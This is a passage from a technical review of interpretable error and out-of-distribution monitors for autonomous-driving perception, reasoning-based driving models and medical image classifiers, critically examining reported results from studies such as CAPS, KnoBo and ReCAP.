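Fine-tuning raised the monitor's recall on pedestrians from 1% to 95%, but it used the mistakes of one detector, SqueezeDet, so the monitor may need retraining when the manufacturer changes the detector. Keser and colleagues did not report concept accuracies after fine-tuning. The monitor may have learned to recognise typical SqueezeDet errors without relying on missing heads and legs, in which case its explanations would be wrong even for correct alarms.

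For every 100 false pedestrian boxes, the monitor catches 95, but at 72% precision it also flags 37 correctly detected pedestrians. A car that ignored every flagged box would ignore those 37 as well, so an alarm is better used to trigger a second check, for example with another sensor. The monitor also can't help with pedestrians the detector misses altogether, because it examines only the boxes the detector draws.

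The study's only comparison is between two concept bottlenecks, on the altered images, with no black-box baseline. An ordinary classifier of the same size, fine-tuned on the same crops, might have caught more errors or fewer, so the effect of using named concepts on error detection is unknown.

### Later work without named concepts

Several members of the group later took up a related problem without using named concepts. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, monitored whole camera images for anything unlike the training data. A large pretrained vision model converts each training image into a vector *f*, and a second model learns which vectors are common. Their best results came from a normalizing flow, a reversible function *g* that maps the training vectors onto a bell-shaped distribution. The score of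 a new image is

log *p*(*f*) = log *N*(*g*(*f*)) + log |det *J*<sub>g</sub>(*f*)|,

where *N* is the density of the bell-shaped distribution and the last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *f*. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is too low.

The test data were recorded street scenes, some with artificial fog, rain or objects added. On real photographs of unexpected obstacles in the road, the best version of the new monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 and let through 16% of obstacle scenes (FPR95). GradNorm, the strongest of seven existing detectors in that test, had an AUROC of 0.80 and let through 43%. The new monitor was weaker on subtle changes, letting through 36% of scenes with light artificial fog and 35% of scenes recorded in real rain.

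A driving system can handle some unfamiliar images correctly, so Keser and colleagues also tested whether a network that labels every pixel in a scene did better on the images their monitor rated familiar. They had trained the network on the same European-style street scenes as the monitor and tested it on Indian roads. Its average overlap with the correct regions was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor picks out harder images, but in this test an improvement of about six points required rejecting three-quarters of the images.

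Fixed concept lists tend to leave out hazards such as obstacles on the road, and in this benchmark a black-box detector found most of the obstacles. An operator couldn't learn from its output what it had found, since a low score means only that the image is unusual. Two of the four vision models in the benchmark, CLIP and Grounding DINO, can also score named phrases, but the study used only their image vectors. The study didn't include the 2023 concept monitor, which judges single boxes, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

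### Ten rules about viewing conditions

A monitor's concepts can also describe the conditions in which a detector tends to fail, such as darkness or low contrast, rather than the detected object. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built such a monitor for a version of YOLOv5. They described each image by eight properties: weather, type of scene, time of day, blur, low contrast, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. The monitor learned rules that use these properties to predict whether the detector will miss an object.

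The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can match one partly. Each rule has a prototype, a typical set of conditions *p*, and the degree to which the current conditions *o* match it is

μ(*o*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖² / σ²),

where σ describes how widely the rule's training images are spread. An image at a distance of σ from the prototype has a match of 0.5, and one at 2σ has a match of 0.2. The rule's prediction is a weighted sum of the eight properties, which is harder to read than the prototype.

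The algorithm learned ten rules from 6,127 recorded images in BDD100k, a large driving dataset. Two of the rules predict missed objects. One describes a very dark city street on a clear night, and the other describes an overcast city street by day with particular values for brightness, contrast and clearness. An engineer can look at a photograph of each rule's prototype and exclude those conditions from the car's operating limits, as Salvi and colleagues did.

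They then tested the rules as a runtime monitor on the validation images within those limits, 87% of the 2,626. The comparison included a black-box neural network as a baseline and a monitor that raised alarms at random. They reported a "safety gain", a "residual hazard" and an "availability cost", which the table gives as shares of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
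|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than its competitors did, but its gain is the smallest in the table. Its recall works out to about 4% and its precision to 55%. It judged 58.9% of the images correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have judged 58.6% correctly. Its advantage was that it seldom interrupted the detector.

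Small differences between the rows mean little. Because the detector and the images are the same for every monitor, errors caught and missed should add up to the same total, but the totals range from 40% to 47%.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the monitor working only in conditions already judged reliable. But the detector still missed objects in about two-fifths of those images, so the monitor had many errors left to catch. More likely, the eight properties don't predict the detector's misses well. The neural network received the same properties and also caught few errors, which suggests that the problem is an incomplete set of concepts more than the use of readable rules.

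A second test counted only dangerous errors, defined as failures to detect a car standing in the lane ahead. These occurred in about 0.5% of images, or roughly a dozen cases. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught about 85% but raised false alarms on 77% of all images. The fuzzy monitor would also be harder to use in a moving car, because the car would have to estimate the weather, scene and time of day, which the test took from labels supplied with the images.

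### Driving models with a layer of phrases

A builder can also put named concepts inside the driving model instead of adding a monitor. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) did this for a model that predicts a car's steering angle and its distance to the vehicle in front. CLIP scores each video frame against 643 phrases, such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity". GPT-3.5 wrote some of the phrases, and others came from human descriptions of driving scenes. A second network predicts the angle and distance from the scores over time.

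Echterhoff and colleagues suggest using the model to explain why a driver or a car has changed its behaviour, although it does not raise alarms. In their results, short gaps went with phrases about nearby vehicles, and long gaps went with "a clear view" or "at night".

The researchers compared the concept scores with unnamed image features on recorded drives from two collections, mostly on highways in Comma2k19 and in cities in NuScenes. The table gives the average error, with distances in metres.

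| Image features | Highway, steering | Highway, distance | City, steering | City, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concept scores | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| CLIP image vectors | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet with an earlier driving model | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The earlier black-box driving model, in the last row, beat the concept model on all four measures. Among the other models in the table, the concept model was the best at judging distance on highways and the worst at steering there.

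These erratic figures are weak evidence about concepts. The concept scores are computed from CLIP's image vectors and can't contain more information than those vectors, so an eightfold difference in distance error probably reflects how training went. The error also varied widely with the number of phrases. For city distance, it was 0.02 metres with 48 phrases picked at random and 4.21 metres with all 643.

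The second network receives the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle in front as well as the concepts, so the concepts aren't a strict bottleneck. The network can estimate the current distance largely from the previous one.

Echterhoff and colleagues also checked whether the phrases were correct. Three crowdworkers watched 50 short clips from each collection and counted how many of the three leading phrases were correct. By majority vote, at least one phrase was correct in 94% of the city clips and 90% of the highway clips. All three were correct in only 23% of individual judgments for the city clips and 19% for the highway clips. An operator given three reasons would therefore usually get at least one that was wrong.

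### Explanations that change with a little noise

The phrases were also unstable. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DRIVE*, retrained the Concept Gridlock model on recorded highway drives and measured how much its explanation changed after a small disturbance. If *T*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the set of the *k* leading concepts for input *x*, the overlap between the explanations before and after is

*V*<sub>k</sub> = |*T*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) ∩ *T*<sub>k</sub>(*x*′)| / *k*.

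With random noise added to the images, the overlap was 0.34 at one noise level and 0.27 at a slightly higher one, so only about three concepts in a list of ten would have stayed. Replacing a tenth of the phrases with synonyms and retraining gave an overlap of 0.30, and small random changes to the model's own weights gave 0.30 to 0.33.

The predictions changed less than the explanations. At the lower noise level, the average distance error rose from 4.6 to 6.3 metres and the steering error from 2.3 to 2.6. A monitor that behaved like this could show an operator mostly different reasons for an alarm from one moment to the next, although nothing in the scene had changed.

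The overlap measure probably exaggerates the problem. The phrase list contains near-duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk", and swapping one for the other counts as a change even though a reader would hardly notice it.

Lai and colleagues propose a repair, DRIVE, that trains the model for another 40 rounds with four additional penalties. Two are meant to keep its leading concepts and predictions close to the original model's. The other two are meant to keep both steady when the input is changed in ways chosen to do the most damage. The overlap in leading concepts rose to between 0.41 and 0.49, so more than half still changed.

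DRIVE's steering error was 2.3 on clean images and 0.67 on noisy ones. Noise is unlikely to make a model three times as accurate, so these figures should be read with caution. A steadier list of phrases isn't necessarily more accurate, since the same wrong phrase can appear consistently.

Later papers attribute the difficulty to how these models handle time and cause. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) argues that bottlenecks with fixed concepts fail to model inputs that change over time, and that language-based methods for video miss position and direction. Its alternative combines relevant features across frames. A driving monitor needs to track change over time because "car on the left" describes both a car pulling away and one cutting in.

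*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looked for concepts inside end-to-end driving models, which plan a path from sensor data without separate perception and planning steps. It found that the models' predictions often depend on learned correlations that may not be causal. A faithful concept explanation would show that a manoeuvre was based on such a correlation, which would help an engineer find faults even though the correlation is a bad reason for the manoeuvre.

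### Checking a car's plan against its stated reasoning

Some recent driving models write down a reason for each manoeuvre. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a monitor for one of them, Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. From camera video, the model produces a short statement, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm if the path doesn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The scenes in the study were simulated reconstructions of real drives.

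Like a concept monitor, this system has a readable step between input and alarm, and that step may be false. It isn't a concept monitor in the strict sense, because a language model judges the match and no fixed list of concept scores determines the alarm.

Yu and colleagues therefore first checked whether each statement was reliable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported the manoeuvre. Of 150 statements, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Statements about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but statements about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

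They then built three monitors and tested them on the 100 reliable statements:

- **The rule-based monitor** translates the statement and the path into a fixed set of action labels, using 200 known phrases, and checks whether the labels match.
- **The ego-frame monitor** gives a judge, usually a language model, the statement and the path's coordinates as seen from the car. The judge rates their agreement from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 sets off the alarm.
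- **The lane-aware monitor** also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and chooses the one that minimises Σ<sub>k</sub> *e*<sub>k</sub>², where *e*<sub>k</sub> is the sideways distance between point *k* of the path and the centre of the lane.

The trash-bin example shows why sideways movement should be measured relative to the lane. The car moved left within its lane, as it had announced, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road curved to the right, the planned path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which would seem to contradict "nudge left" if the lane were ignored.

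Human annotators judged 26 of the 100 paths inconsistent with their statements and, separately, judged nine unsafe. The table shows how many of each kind the monitors flagged. The last two rows are baselines that don't use the statement. SelfOracle is a black-box detector of unusual camera images, and the headway rule raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

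| Monitor | Inconsistent (of 26) | Consistent (of 74) | Unsafe (of 9) | Safe (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Ego-frame, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| SelfOracle, better version | – | – | 3 | 16 |
| Two-second headway | – | – | 4 | 33 |

The strongest monitor was lane-aware and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It detected inconsistency with 84% precision and 81% recall. Lane information improved the results of all four judges in the study, and a small open model that had it did better than Opus 5.5 without it.

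The same monitor caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, more than twice as many as the black box, but it raised two more false alarms. Nine cases is a small sample, and Yu and colleagues describe the baselines as simple reference points. They also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes. The monitor caught seven of these, the headway rule caught four, and SelfOracle caught one or two.

No consistency check can catch an unsafe path when the car does exactly what it announced. This was true of two of the nine unsafe paths and five of the 15.

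The need for reliable statements is a larger limitation. Human annotators had removed the 50 unreliable ones, which a car can't do while driving. The full set of 150 contained 17 unsafe paths, so eight of those paths were left out of the test because their statements were unreliable.

False alarms would also be a problem. The best monitor flagged 18 of 91 safe paths, or 20%. At that rate, if one path in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one alarm in 250 would be for an unsafe path. The model makes ten plans a second, so checking every plan would produce about two false alarms a second. With the small open model as the judge, requiring two inconsistent plans in a row raised precision in detecting inconsistency from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

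Speed is also a constraint. The small open model took about 30 seconds per plan, and a larger hosted model took nearly four seconds. Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, took a tenth of a second, almost fast enough to keep up. However, it flagged twice as many safe paths as Opus 5.5 and does not explain its verdicts.

Agreement between a statement and a path doesn't prove that the statement caused the path. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its driving, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, had no effect. With a model like ORION, the monitor would compare the path with a description that played no part in producing it.

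### A stronger black box and a test on the road

*EvoEye* (2026) describes a more capable black-box monitor than SelfOracle. It predicts collisions from signals inside Baidu's Apollo driving system, and its developers tested it in simulated highway and city traffic. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 38 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the strongest baseline in one setting and 30 points more in the other. Its median warning came 4.2 and 2.8 seconds ahead, and each check took about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Yu and colleagues used a different driving system and different hazards, so the results can't show which approach is better, but EvoEye's speed and warning times would be hard to match.

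Readable rules can be just as fast when they work on quantities that the car already measures. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool that checks written rules about probability and time, ran on a real vehicle for two hours. It used a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, to check 60 safety rules 85 times a second without missing a deadline.

The rules used the output of the car's own perception system, including the objects it had detected in camera images. The certified monitors that Hoxha and colleagues tested on recorded Waymo traffic also didn't use raw camera images. Such rules are easy to read and check, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian is missing from the rules' input too.

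## Evidence from medical imaging

Doctors already describe images through named findings, such as spikes around a lung nodule or a blue-white veil over a mole, so medical images suit concept models. But most studies in this field test interpretable models that diagnose disease themselves, rather than monitors that judge an AI system. A skin classifier that lists its findings and is right 85% of the time is useful for diagnosis, but the list doesn't by itself show which answers are wrong.

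*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) is typical of diagnostic work. A vision-language model scores skin findings, and a language model uses the scores to diagnose "melanoma" or "nevus" (a harmless mole). On three public image collections, the best combinations of models beat an ordinary concept bottleneck by about 8, 1.5 and 5 percentage points in balanced accuracy. General-purpose models such as CLIP scored the findings poorly, and the system then often called melanomas harmless. The tests measured whether the diagnoses were right, but not whether the concept scores could warn of a wrong one.

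### CAPS: pushing an activation towards the predicted class

Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, tested a monitor directly. Their method, CAPS ("class-conditioned activation perturbations"), looks for out-of-distribution images by means of sparse-autoencoder features. It works in four steps:

1. For each class, CAPS averages the strength of every feature over the training images and keeps the 20 strongest features.
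2. It adds up the directions of those 20 features and scales the sum to length 1, which gives one concept vector *v*<sub>c</sub> per class.
3. When the network assigns a new image to class *c*, CAPS adds the class's concept vector, multiplied by a strength β, to the image's final-layer activation *h*.
4. It recomputes the class score ℓ<sub>c</sub> and raises an alarm if the score has shifted too much.

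The alarm signal is therefore

Δℓ<sub>c</sub> = ℓ<sub>c</sub>(*h* + β*v*<sub>c</sub>) − ℓ<sub>c</sub>(*h*).

The network rescales its activation before computing class scores, so adding a direction that is already strong in the activation changes the scores little. In a simplified example, the activation has two numbers, the network rescales it to length 1, and the class score is the first number after rescaling. The concept vector is (1, 0) and β is 1. A familiar image has the activation (4, 3) and a score of 4/5 = 0.80. Adding the vector gives (5, 3) and a score of 0.86, a shift of 0.06. An unfamiliar image that the network puts in the same class has the activation (3, 4). Adding the vector raises its score from 0.60 to 0.71, a shift of 0.11. A threshold of 0.08 would flag only the unfamiliar image.

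For the rescaling that these networks actually use, and for small β, the shift is approximately

Δℓ<sub>c</sub> ≈ (β/σ) [*w*·*v* − (*w*·**1**)(**1**·*v*)/*d* − ((*h* − μ)·*v*)(*w*·(*h* − μ))/(*d*σ²)].

Here *w* holds the weights for the predicted class, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the *d* numbers in *h*, and **1** is a vector of ones. The first two terms in the brackets are the same for every image with the same predicted class. The third contains (*h* − μ)·*v*, which measures how well the image already matches the concept vector.

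The third term also multiplies this match by *w*·(*h* − μ), which largely determines the class score. A large shift can therefore mean that the class's concepts are missing, that the network was not very confident, or both. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested bottlenecks with a meaningless vector in place of the concept vector. Chhetri and colleagues did not run this check, so their results don't show how much of the detection depends on the concepts.

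### CAPS against black-box detectors

Chhetri and colleagues compared CAPS with 12 other detectors on three kinds of image. The table shows five of the 13 detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an activation lies from the average of each class, allowing for how the activation's values vary together. NECO also works on the network's activations. NERO, which Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues had proposed as an explainable detector for endoscopy (*NERO*, 2025), compares each neuron's contribution to the answer with the usual pattern for the class. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95 (here the share of unfamiliar images that pass).

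| Detector | Retinal scans | Bowel tissue samples | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 0.937 / 24.8% | 0.953 / 23.2% | 0.796 / 55.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 / 28.5% | 0.935 / 26.4% | 0.841 / 40.7% |
| NECO | 0.848 / 36.4% | 0.947 / 23.8% | 0.600 / 71.9% |
| NERO | 0.768 / 49.6% | 0.744 / 83.2% | 0.766 / 55.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 0.518 / 96.4% | 0.922 / 32.4% | 0.510 / 97.2% |

CAPS was the best of all 13 methods on retinal scans and tissue samples, although its lead over NECO on tissue was tiny. On endoscopy it let through 55% of the unfamiliar images, against 41% for Mahalanobis. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small training set, which had 2,400 images, compared with more than 60,000 in each of the other two. Performance on endoscopy also varied noticeably with the number of features and the strength β. Hospitals that want a monitor for an uncommon examination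 will often have small training sets too.

The researchers left some classes out of training and used images from those classes as the unfamiliar ones. The retinal network was trained on healthy eyes and one disease, and the test added two other conditions. The tissue network was trained without tumour tissue or the connective tissue around it. This imitates a disease that is new to the network, so every answer on such an image is an error. The test did not include images from a new hospital or scanner, where the disease is familiar and only the picture looks different, and it did not count errors on familiar classes.

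CAPS is harder to interpret than its use of concepts suggests. It merges 20 features into one vector, so an alarm comes with a single number, and anyone who wants a reason has to look up the individual features afterwards. To check these features, Chhetri and colleagues showed one clinician groups of images that activated the same feature, without saying how the images had been chosen. The clinician recognised shared content, such as the opening of the appendix, and picked out an added image that didn't belong. However, the researchers had chosen the added images because the network was confident about them while the feature was nearly inactive. The test shows that some features have a visible meaning, but it doesn't measure how often alarms come with correct reasons.

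Faecal staining, one of the shared properties, is easy to name but probably reflects how well the patient had prepared for the examination more than it reflects anatomy. A monitor that treats staining as a feature of "normal" images could flag a clean bowel.

### Detecting errors in tumour outlines

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) comes closer to the standard that Guérin and colleagues proposed, because its monitor looks for errors instead of unfamiliar images. The monitored network outlines prostate cancer in scans. The monitor uses sparse-autoencoder features from inside the network to predict where the outline is wrong, and the system can then delete regions wrongly marked as cancer.

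The researchers trained the detector on the PI-CAI collection and tested it unchanged on Prostate158. It did better on every reported measure than baselines that rely on the network's confidence. For those baselines, settings that caught more failures also produced worse outlines. Some of the detector's most important features respond to the edge of the gland and to tissue outside the prostate. A radiologist could use an explanation based on these features, because a supposed prostate tumour outside the gland is suspect.

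Confidence is a weak baseline, since in the CAPS tests the maximum softmax probability was barely better than guessing on two of the three kinds of image. A comparison with a black-box network trained on the same errors would better show how much performance a monitor loses by using features that people can inspect.

### KnoBo: concepts from medical texts

A diagnostic model could independently check another system, much as the driving monitor of Keser and colleagues checks an object detector, but it would have to stay reliable when patients and equipment change. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tried to make models reliable in this way by choosing their concepts from medical literature. They called these models knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks, or KnoBo.

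Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages from PubMed, a database of medical research, and write 150 yes/no questions for each kind of image, such as "Is there lung collapse?" For chest X-rays, they had 377,110 images with written reports. A second language model judged from the reports whether each finding was present, and they trained one small classifier per question on those judgments. Skin images had no reports, so an image-reading version of GPT-4 wrote captions for about 57,000 of them.

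A linear layer turns the answers into a diagnosis. During training, a penalty discourages weights that contradict medical knowledge:

*L*<sub>prior</sub> = (1/(*N* · *N*<sub>C</sub>)) Σ |tanh(*w*<sub>y,c</sub>) − *s*<sub>y,c</sub>|.

The sum runs over all *N* diagnoses and *N*<sub>C</sub> concepts, and *w*<sub>y,c</sub> is the weight of concept *c* for diagnosis *y*. The sign *s*<sub>y,c</sub> is +1 if a language model predicts that the concept supports the diagnosis and −1 if it predicts that the concept counts against it. When the sign is +1, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum and a weight of −1 adds 1.76.

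Yang and colleagues tested the models on ten deliberately confounded data sets. In a set confounded by sex, for example, the sick patients in the training images might all be men and the healthy ones all women, while the test images reverse this. A model that has learned to recognise sex instead of disease then misclassifies nearly every test image. The confounders in the five X-ray sets were sex, age, race, the patient's position and the source of the images. Those in the five skin sets were sex, age, skin colour, the site on the body and the hospital. Ten further data sets were not confounded in this way. The table gives average accuracy.

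| Model | X-ray, same pattern as training | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary data | Skin, same pattern | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, fully trained | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Black box, linear layer only | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Black box pretrained on the concept data | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
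| KnoBo's concepts plus a residual | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

On reversed data, KnoBo beat the fully trained black box by 42 points on X-rays and 23 on skin images. The gap was largest on the skin dataset confounded by hospital, where KnoBo reached 77.5% and the black box 10.0%. On ordinary data, KnoBo was close to the best black box on X-rays but about six points behind on skin images. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall on skin images to having too little data to learn the concepts.

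KnoBo also relied on the confounding factors to some extent. On X-rays where the confounding was reversed, its accuracy was 38.8% for age and 45.3% for position, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. Concept leakage may be one reason, because the concept classifiers use image features that also reflect age and position.

Adding a residual path to KnoBo's own concepts (fourth row) removed nearly all of the robustness and gave almost the same results as the linear black box. The effect resembles leakage poisoning. The black box in the third row learned from the data behind KnoBo's concepts but could use any feature. On reversed X-rays it came within four points of KnoBo, so much of the benefit there came from the medical training data, not from restricting the decision to named findings. The restriction seems to have mattered more on skin images.

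A complete reversal is a much harsher test than an ordinary change of hospital. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which a change of scanner manufacturer or protocol lowered the AUROC by 0.05 on average. KnoBo's advantage is therefore likely to be smaller in practice than on the reversed sets.

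### Concept models on data from elsewhere

Later work found that using medical concepts does not guarantee robustness to more realistic changes. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, trained concept bottlenecks on one collection of skin or blood-cell images and tested them on others. The new skin images showed more varied skin tones and rarer diseases, and the new blood images came from different stains and devices. They also tried another group's method, different from KnoBo's, for adding clinical knowledge during training. The table gives accuracy for two standard image networks. The last column shows accuracy after applying He and colleagues' proposed repair to the model without added knowledge.

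| Test | Original data | New data | New data, with clinical knowledge | New data, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 75.3% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 70.3% |
| Skin, ResNet34 | 77.7% | 62.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| Blood cells, Scirep, VGG16 | 99.7% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Blood cells, Scirep, ResNet34 | 99.8% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Blood cells, Raabin, VGG16 | 99.7% | 75.1% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
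| Blood cells, Raabin, ResNet34 | 99.8% | 37.4% | 16.7% | 55.0% |

In the worst case, performance fell from 99.8% to 37.4%, and adding clinical knowledge lowered it further. The cell bodies look pink in the Raabin images but were mostly blue in the training images, so concepts about colour no longer meant the same thing. A doctor would recognise that the stain was different, but the model treated the colour as a property of the cell.

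The repair needs four labelled images per class from the new source. It compares the concept scores on those images with stored averages from the original data. If a concept's scores differ unusually from those averages for more than half of the classes, the method sets its score to zero. If a concept that normally identifies a class has become unstable, the method doubles its score. The repair improved accuracy in all six cases, though often by less than two points. Ordinary retraining on the same images raised accuracy in the worst case to 75.7% but lowered accuracy on the original blood cells to 63.0%.

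In a monitor, a concept that the repair had set to zero could not raise an alarm, and a doubled score would no longer measure how strongly the finding is present. He and colleagues also tested only concept models, so it is unclear whether a black box would have lost more or less. Black boxes do perform worse after the same kind of change. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that seven common network designs, each trained on four public X-ray collections in turn, performed significantly worse on the collections they had not been trained on.

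*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, September 2026) adds a test of what the concepts contribute. The researchers trained a model to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant with the help of eight attributes that radiologists use, such as spikes and lobes on the nodule's surface. They then tested it on a separate dataset, LNDb, without changing the model or its threshold.

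| Measure | Held-out original data | LNDb |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.944 | 0.787 |
| Malignant nodules found | 87.2% | 63.5% |
| Benign nodules recognised | 87.4% | 83.1% |

The model missed 27 of the 74 malignant nodules in LNDb. The reference labels are radiologists' ratings on a five-point scale, and 24 of the 27 missed nodules had an average rating of exactly 4, the lowest that counted as malignant. The study left out nodules with ratings in the middle of the scale, so the cases would be harder in a clinic than in the test.

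Ali and colleagues tested how much the named attributes mattered in a model with a residual path, which lets unnamed features also affect the diagnosis. Changing the attribute scores changed none of the diagnoses, and a version that used only the unnamed features did about as well as the full model. Learning the attributes seems to have improved the network's features during training, but the scores a doctor would see had almost no influence on the diagnosis.

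Other lung models do depend on their concepts. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong concept scores with radiologists' labels raised AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules and by 0.034 and 0.011 for two kinds of breast abnormality. This correction assumes someone already knows which scores are wrong.

Tests on outside data are rare. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, found them in two of 61 studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, which covers imaging models in general, found them in 40 of 213, and most of those 40 used another public benchmark instead of scans collected at other hospitals. Ali and colleagues also call external validation relatively uncommon in their field.

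### ReCAP: right diagnoses with wrong findings

In the lung study, the attribute scores were less accurate for nodules that the model misclassified, with an average concept error of 0.182 compared with 0.130 for the others. Concept error could therefore be a useful warning sign, but a monitor can't measure it directly because nobody has labelled the patient's scan. The obvious substitute is the model's uncertainty about each concept.

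Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, examined both the errors and this substitute. Their diagnostic method, ReCAP, requests one concept at a time from a fixed concept predictor and stops when the diagnosis is clear enough. The predictor answers "present" or "absent", or gives no answer if its uncertainty is above a threshold. To choose the next concept, ReCAP tries to lower

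*R*(*H*) = *p*(*H*)² (1 − Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y* | *H*)²).

Here *H* is the list of answers so far, *p*(*H*) is the share of cases that would give these answers, and *p*(*y* | *H*) is the probability of diagnosis *y* among those cases. *R* is the chance that two randomly drawn cases both fit these answers but have different diagnoses.

Suppose half of all cases are melanomas and the rest are moles. Before ReCAP asks any question, *R* is 1 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.5. A concept that separates melanomas from moles perfectly lowers *R* to 0. A concept that is present in half of the cases regardless of diagnosis lowers it to 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125, although on its own it is no help in making the diagnosis. A concept found only in melanomas, and in a tenth of all cases, lowers *R* to about 0.36 on average. ReCAP would therefore ask about the irrelevant concept before the rare but decisive one.

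This preference helps when findings matter only in combination, like the indicator and the turning car in the earlier example. The usual rule picks the most informative single concept. In a simulation with such a pair, its accuracy was 62% after one question, compared with 51% for ReCAP. After two questions, ReCAP reached 80%. The usual rule stayed between 70% and 81% after two to seven questions. When the researchers weakened or removed the interaction, the usual rule did better.

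ReCAP's guarantee concerns how far *R* falls. After *k* questions, the average reduction is at least

1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

of what the best possible strategy could achieve with *k* questions. The proof rests on diminishing returns, meaning that a question's expected benefit never grows after other questions have been answered. Each step of ReCAP therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best strategy, and after *k* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of its original size, which is never more than 1/*e*, or 37%. If ReCAP's estimates of the benefit are off by up to ε, the bound falls by 2*k*ε. On knee X-rays, where Nahiduzzaman and colleagues could compute the best strategy exactly, ReCAP achieved at least 98.9% of its value.

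The guarantee holds even with an imperfect concept predictor because it treats the predictor's answers as fixed, whether they are right or wrong, and the best strategy in the comparison receives the same answers. It therefore doesn't limit the number of false findings or wrong diagnoses. A separate result shows that if at most a share *q* of the predictor's answers are wrong, whatever it has answered before, then an explanation with *n* findings contains at most *qn* false ones on average. An overall error rate measured on test images isn't enough to establish that condition, because errors may cluster in certain kinds of case.

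The main evidence that ReCAP's explanations are more accurate comes from experiments by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues on retinal photographs, breast ultrasound, skin images, knee X-rays and blood cells. With ReCAP, 9.6% of correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong finding, compared with 27.1% for the most reliable earlier method. ReCAP also used fewer findings on average (2.0 versus 4.7) and had higher diagnostic accuracy (85.8% versus 83.8%).

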